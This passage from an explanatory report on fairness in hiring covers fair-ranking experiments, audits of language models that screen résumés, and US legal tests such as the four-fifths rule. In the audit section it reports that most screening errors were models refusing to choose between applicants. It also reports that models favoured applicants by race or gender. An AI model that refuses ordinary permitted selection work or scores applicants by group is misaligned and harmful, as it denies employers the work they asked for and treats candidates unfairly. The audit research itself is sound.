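The method works much better in practice than one would expect from the theorem. Mehrotra and Vishnoi tested it by ranking 25 out of 500 candidates and scoring the lists on a scale where 1 means equal numbers from every group throughout. They used slack over a thousand times smaller than in the theorem, so the results support limits on expected numbers but do not test the guarantee.

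The first experiment used artificial data with the error rates from the example above, 40% for the minority and 10% for the majority. The adjusted method scored .81 and kept at least 98% of the maximum utility. Sorting without any fairness rule scored .75. Three existing fair-ranking methods, which treated the most likely label as certain, scored at most .68 under strict limits, so their lists were less fair than those sorted without a fairness rule.

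The second experiment used Google image results for occupations with strong gender stereotypes, and a classifier estimated the gender of the person in each image. The adjusted method scored .81, and the three existing methods scored at most .77. In the third experiment, the researchers guessed the gender and race of chess players from their names and aimed for equal numbers from four groups. The adjusted method scored .67 and the others about .61, and here every method improved on the sorted list.

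The probabilities in the last two experiments were quite inaccurate. Of the images that the classifier gave a 25% to 50% chance of showing a man, over 75% did. Of the chess players given more than a 75% chance of being non-White men, only 31% were. The method still did better than the alternatives, which is encouraging for employers who can't get good probabilities. But errors may also be related, for instance if a name-based tool misclassifies everyone from one community, and related errors don't cancel out further down the list. Applicants who misstate their group to gain an advantage also violate the model's assumptions, as Mehrotra and Vishnoi acknowledge.

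### Audits of language models that screen résumés

Some employers now use language models to screen applicants. Researchers usually audit these models with matched résumés that differ only in signals such as the name, a method economists developed to test human employers.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, using four pairs of fictitious applicants per posting. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone screen.

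Out of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443. This is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of White applicants (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 2.43). A large field experiment with human employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favored Black applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

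Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 reversed the bias. This is plausible, but the study included only one model from 2023, so it can't show that models of that time generally favored White applicants.

An audit's result can also depend on what the auditor asks the model to do. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (*Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. One of the models came from DeepSeek, but in the audit by Gao and colleagues, a DeepSeek model had favored women for phone screens by 2.12 points.

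Besides names and pronouns, the résumés in the salary study differed in their job descriptions, with terms such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. When Keita and colleagues used the same descriptions for both, so that only the name, title and pronouns differed, three of four models still gave men higher salary estimates in the recruiter role, but only one did in the expert role. Where this effect was clear, it explained about a third to three fifths of the original gap.

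A model can also treat groups equally and still choose badly. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick the better applicant, using pairs in which one résumé had all the relevant qualifications of the other and up to three more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better applicant 96% of the time. When the résumés differed by only one qualification, GPT-5 picked the better applicant in 83% to 90% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B in 44% to 50%. Most errors were refusals to choose. When the applicants were equally qualified and the models had to choose one, they selected White men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

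### From a gap to a shortlist

None of these three studies measured a top-K list. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, a model could answer yes for any number of applicants. If it answers yes for 600 out of 1,000, the employer still needs another way to choose ten. The name changed GPT-3.5-turbo's answer in only 5.8% of pairs, and those applicants may have been far below the top ten or right at the cutoff.

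A gap in scores has the same limitation. In the pool of ten, a model that takes .04 off every group B score leaves the shortlist as A A A B, and one that takes off .11 leaves group B with no places. The effect depends on how many candidates are close to the cutoff, which an average gap does not show.

Matched résumés also cannot detect unfairness that comes from unequal access to good schools or jobs, because they give both applicants the same ones.

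Castleman and colleagues argue that a model that compares pairs correctly can also rank a larger pool, which is true if the model never makes a mistake. If it compares each pair correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent, the best of ten applicants wins all nine comparisons only 69% of the time. An auditor who wants to know who reaches the top K therefore has to run the whole ranking.

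Yashwant and colleagues check a finished ranking by testing whether a demographic signal changes a candidate's score or rank, whether it moves the candidate across the cutoff, and whether such moves harm one group more than others. They tried nine measures on artificial résumés for 100 candidates and five jobs, with ten versions of each résumé, including a neutral one. Score changes and the share of candidates who stayed in the top K were within tolerance for every version. The average change in rank and the quality of the ranking were borderline.

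One of these borderline results was for the neutral version, which contained no added demographic signal. An audit with many measures also produces false alarms. Nine measures and ten versions give 90 results, and at a significance level of 5%, four or five of them would fail by chance even if the system were perfectly fair. Yashwant and colleagues correct for this. They recommend using several measures, which is sensible if the auditor decides in advance which results would count as a failure.

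### The ratios in legal audits

The best-known legal test in the United States is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978. It divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and treats a ratio below 80% as a sign of adverse impact. Suppose groups A and B each have five applicants. With the shortlist A A A B, three applicants from A and one from B get interviews, so the ratio is 33%. With A A B B, two from each group get interviews, so the ratio is 100%.

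The four-fifths rule has just lost its official backing. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC has approved a final rule withdrawing the guidelines. The commission voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026), which adds that employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII. They can therefore still be sued over their selection rates, though they no longer have the agency's benchmark for judging those rates. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

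On the day of the vote on the guidelines, the EEOC also ended a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of companies report their workforce demographics (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*, 2026). Companies now have one less reason to collect the group labels that an audit needs.

The four-fifths rule is not well suited to short lists. When four names are drawn at random from the pool of ten, the ratio falls below 80% for one group or the other in 52% of draws. For ten places and 1,000 applicants in two equal groups, only an exact 5–5 split passes, so about three quarters of random draws fail. Wilson and colleagues also point out that the 80% threshold comes from legal precedent and tradition, and that no empirical evidence shows it works better than 70% or 90%. Like any rule based on counts, the ratio also doesn't account for order or merit.

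New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules use the same ratio for tools that select people. For tools that score people, they instead compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

A ranking can pass the four-fifths rule at the median score but fail it on a shortlist. Suppose 1,000 applicants come from two groups of 500. Scores are normally distributed within each group, and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54% of group A and 46% of group B score above the median, a ratio of 85%, which would pass the rule. But if the employer interviews the ten highest scorers, the expected split is 6.3 places for group A and 3.7 for group B, a ratio of 59%. An audit of a tool that produces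 shortlists should calculate the ratio at the cutoff the employer uses, and over many shortlists.
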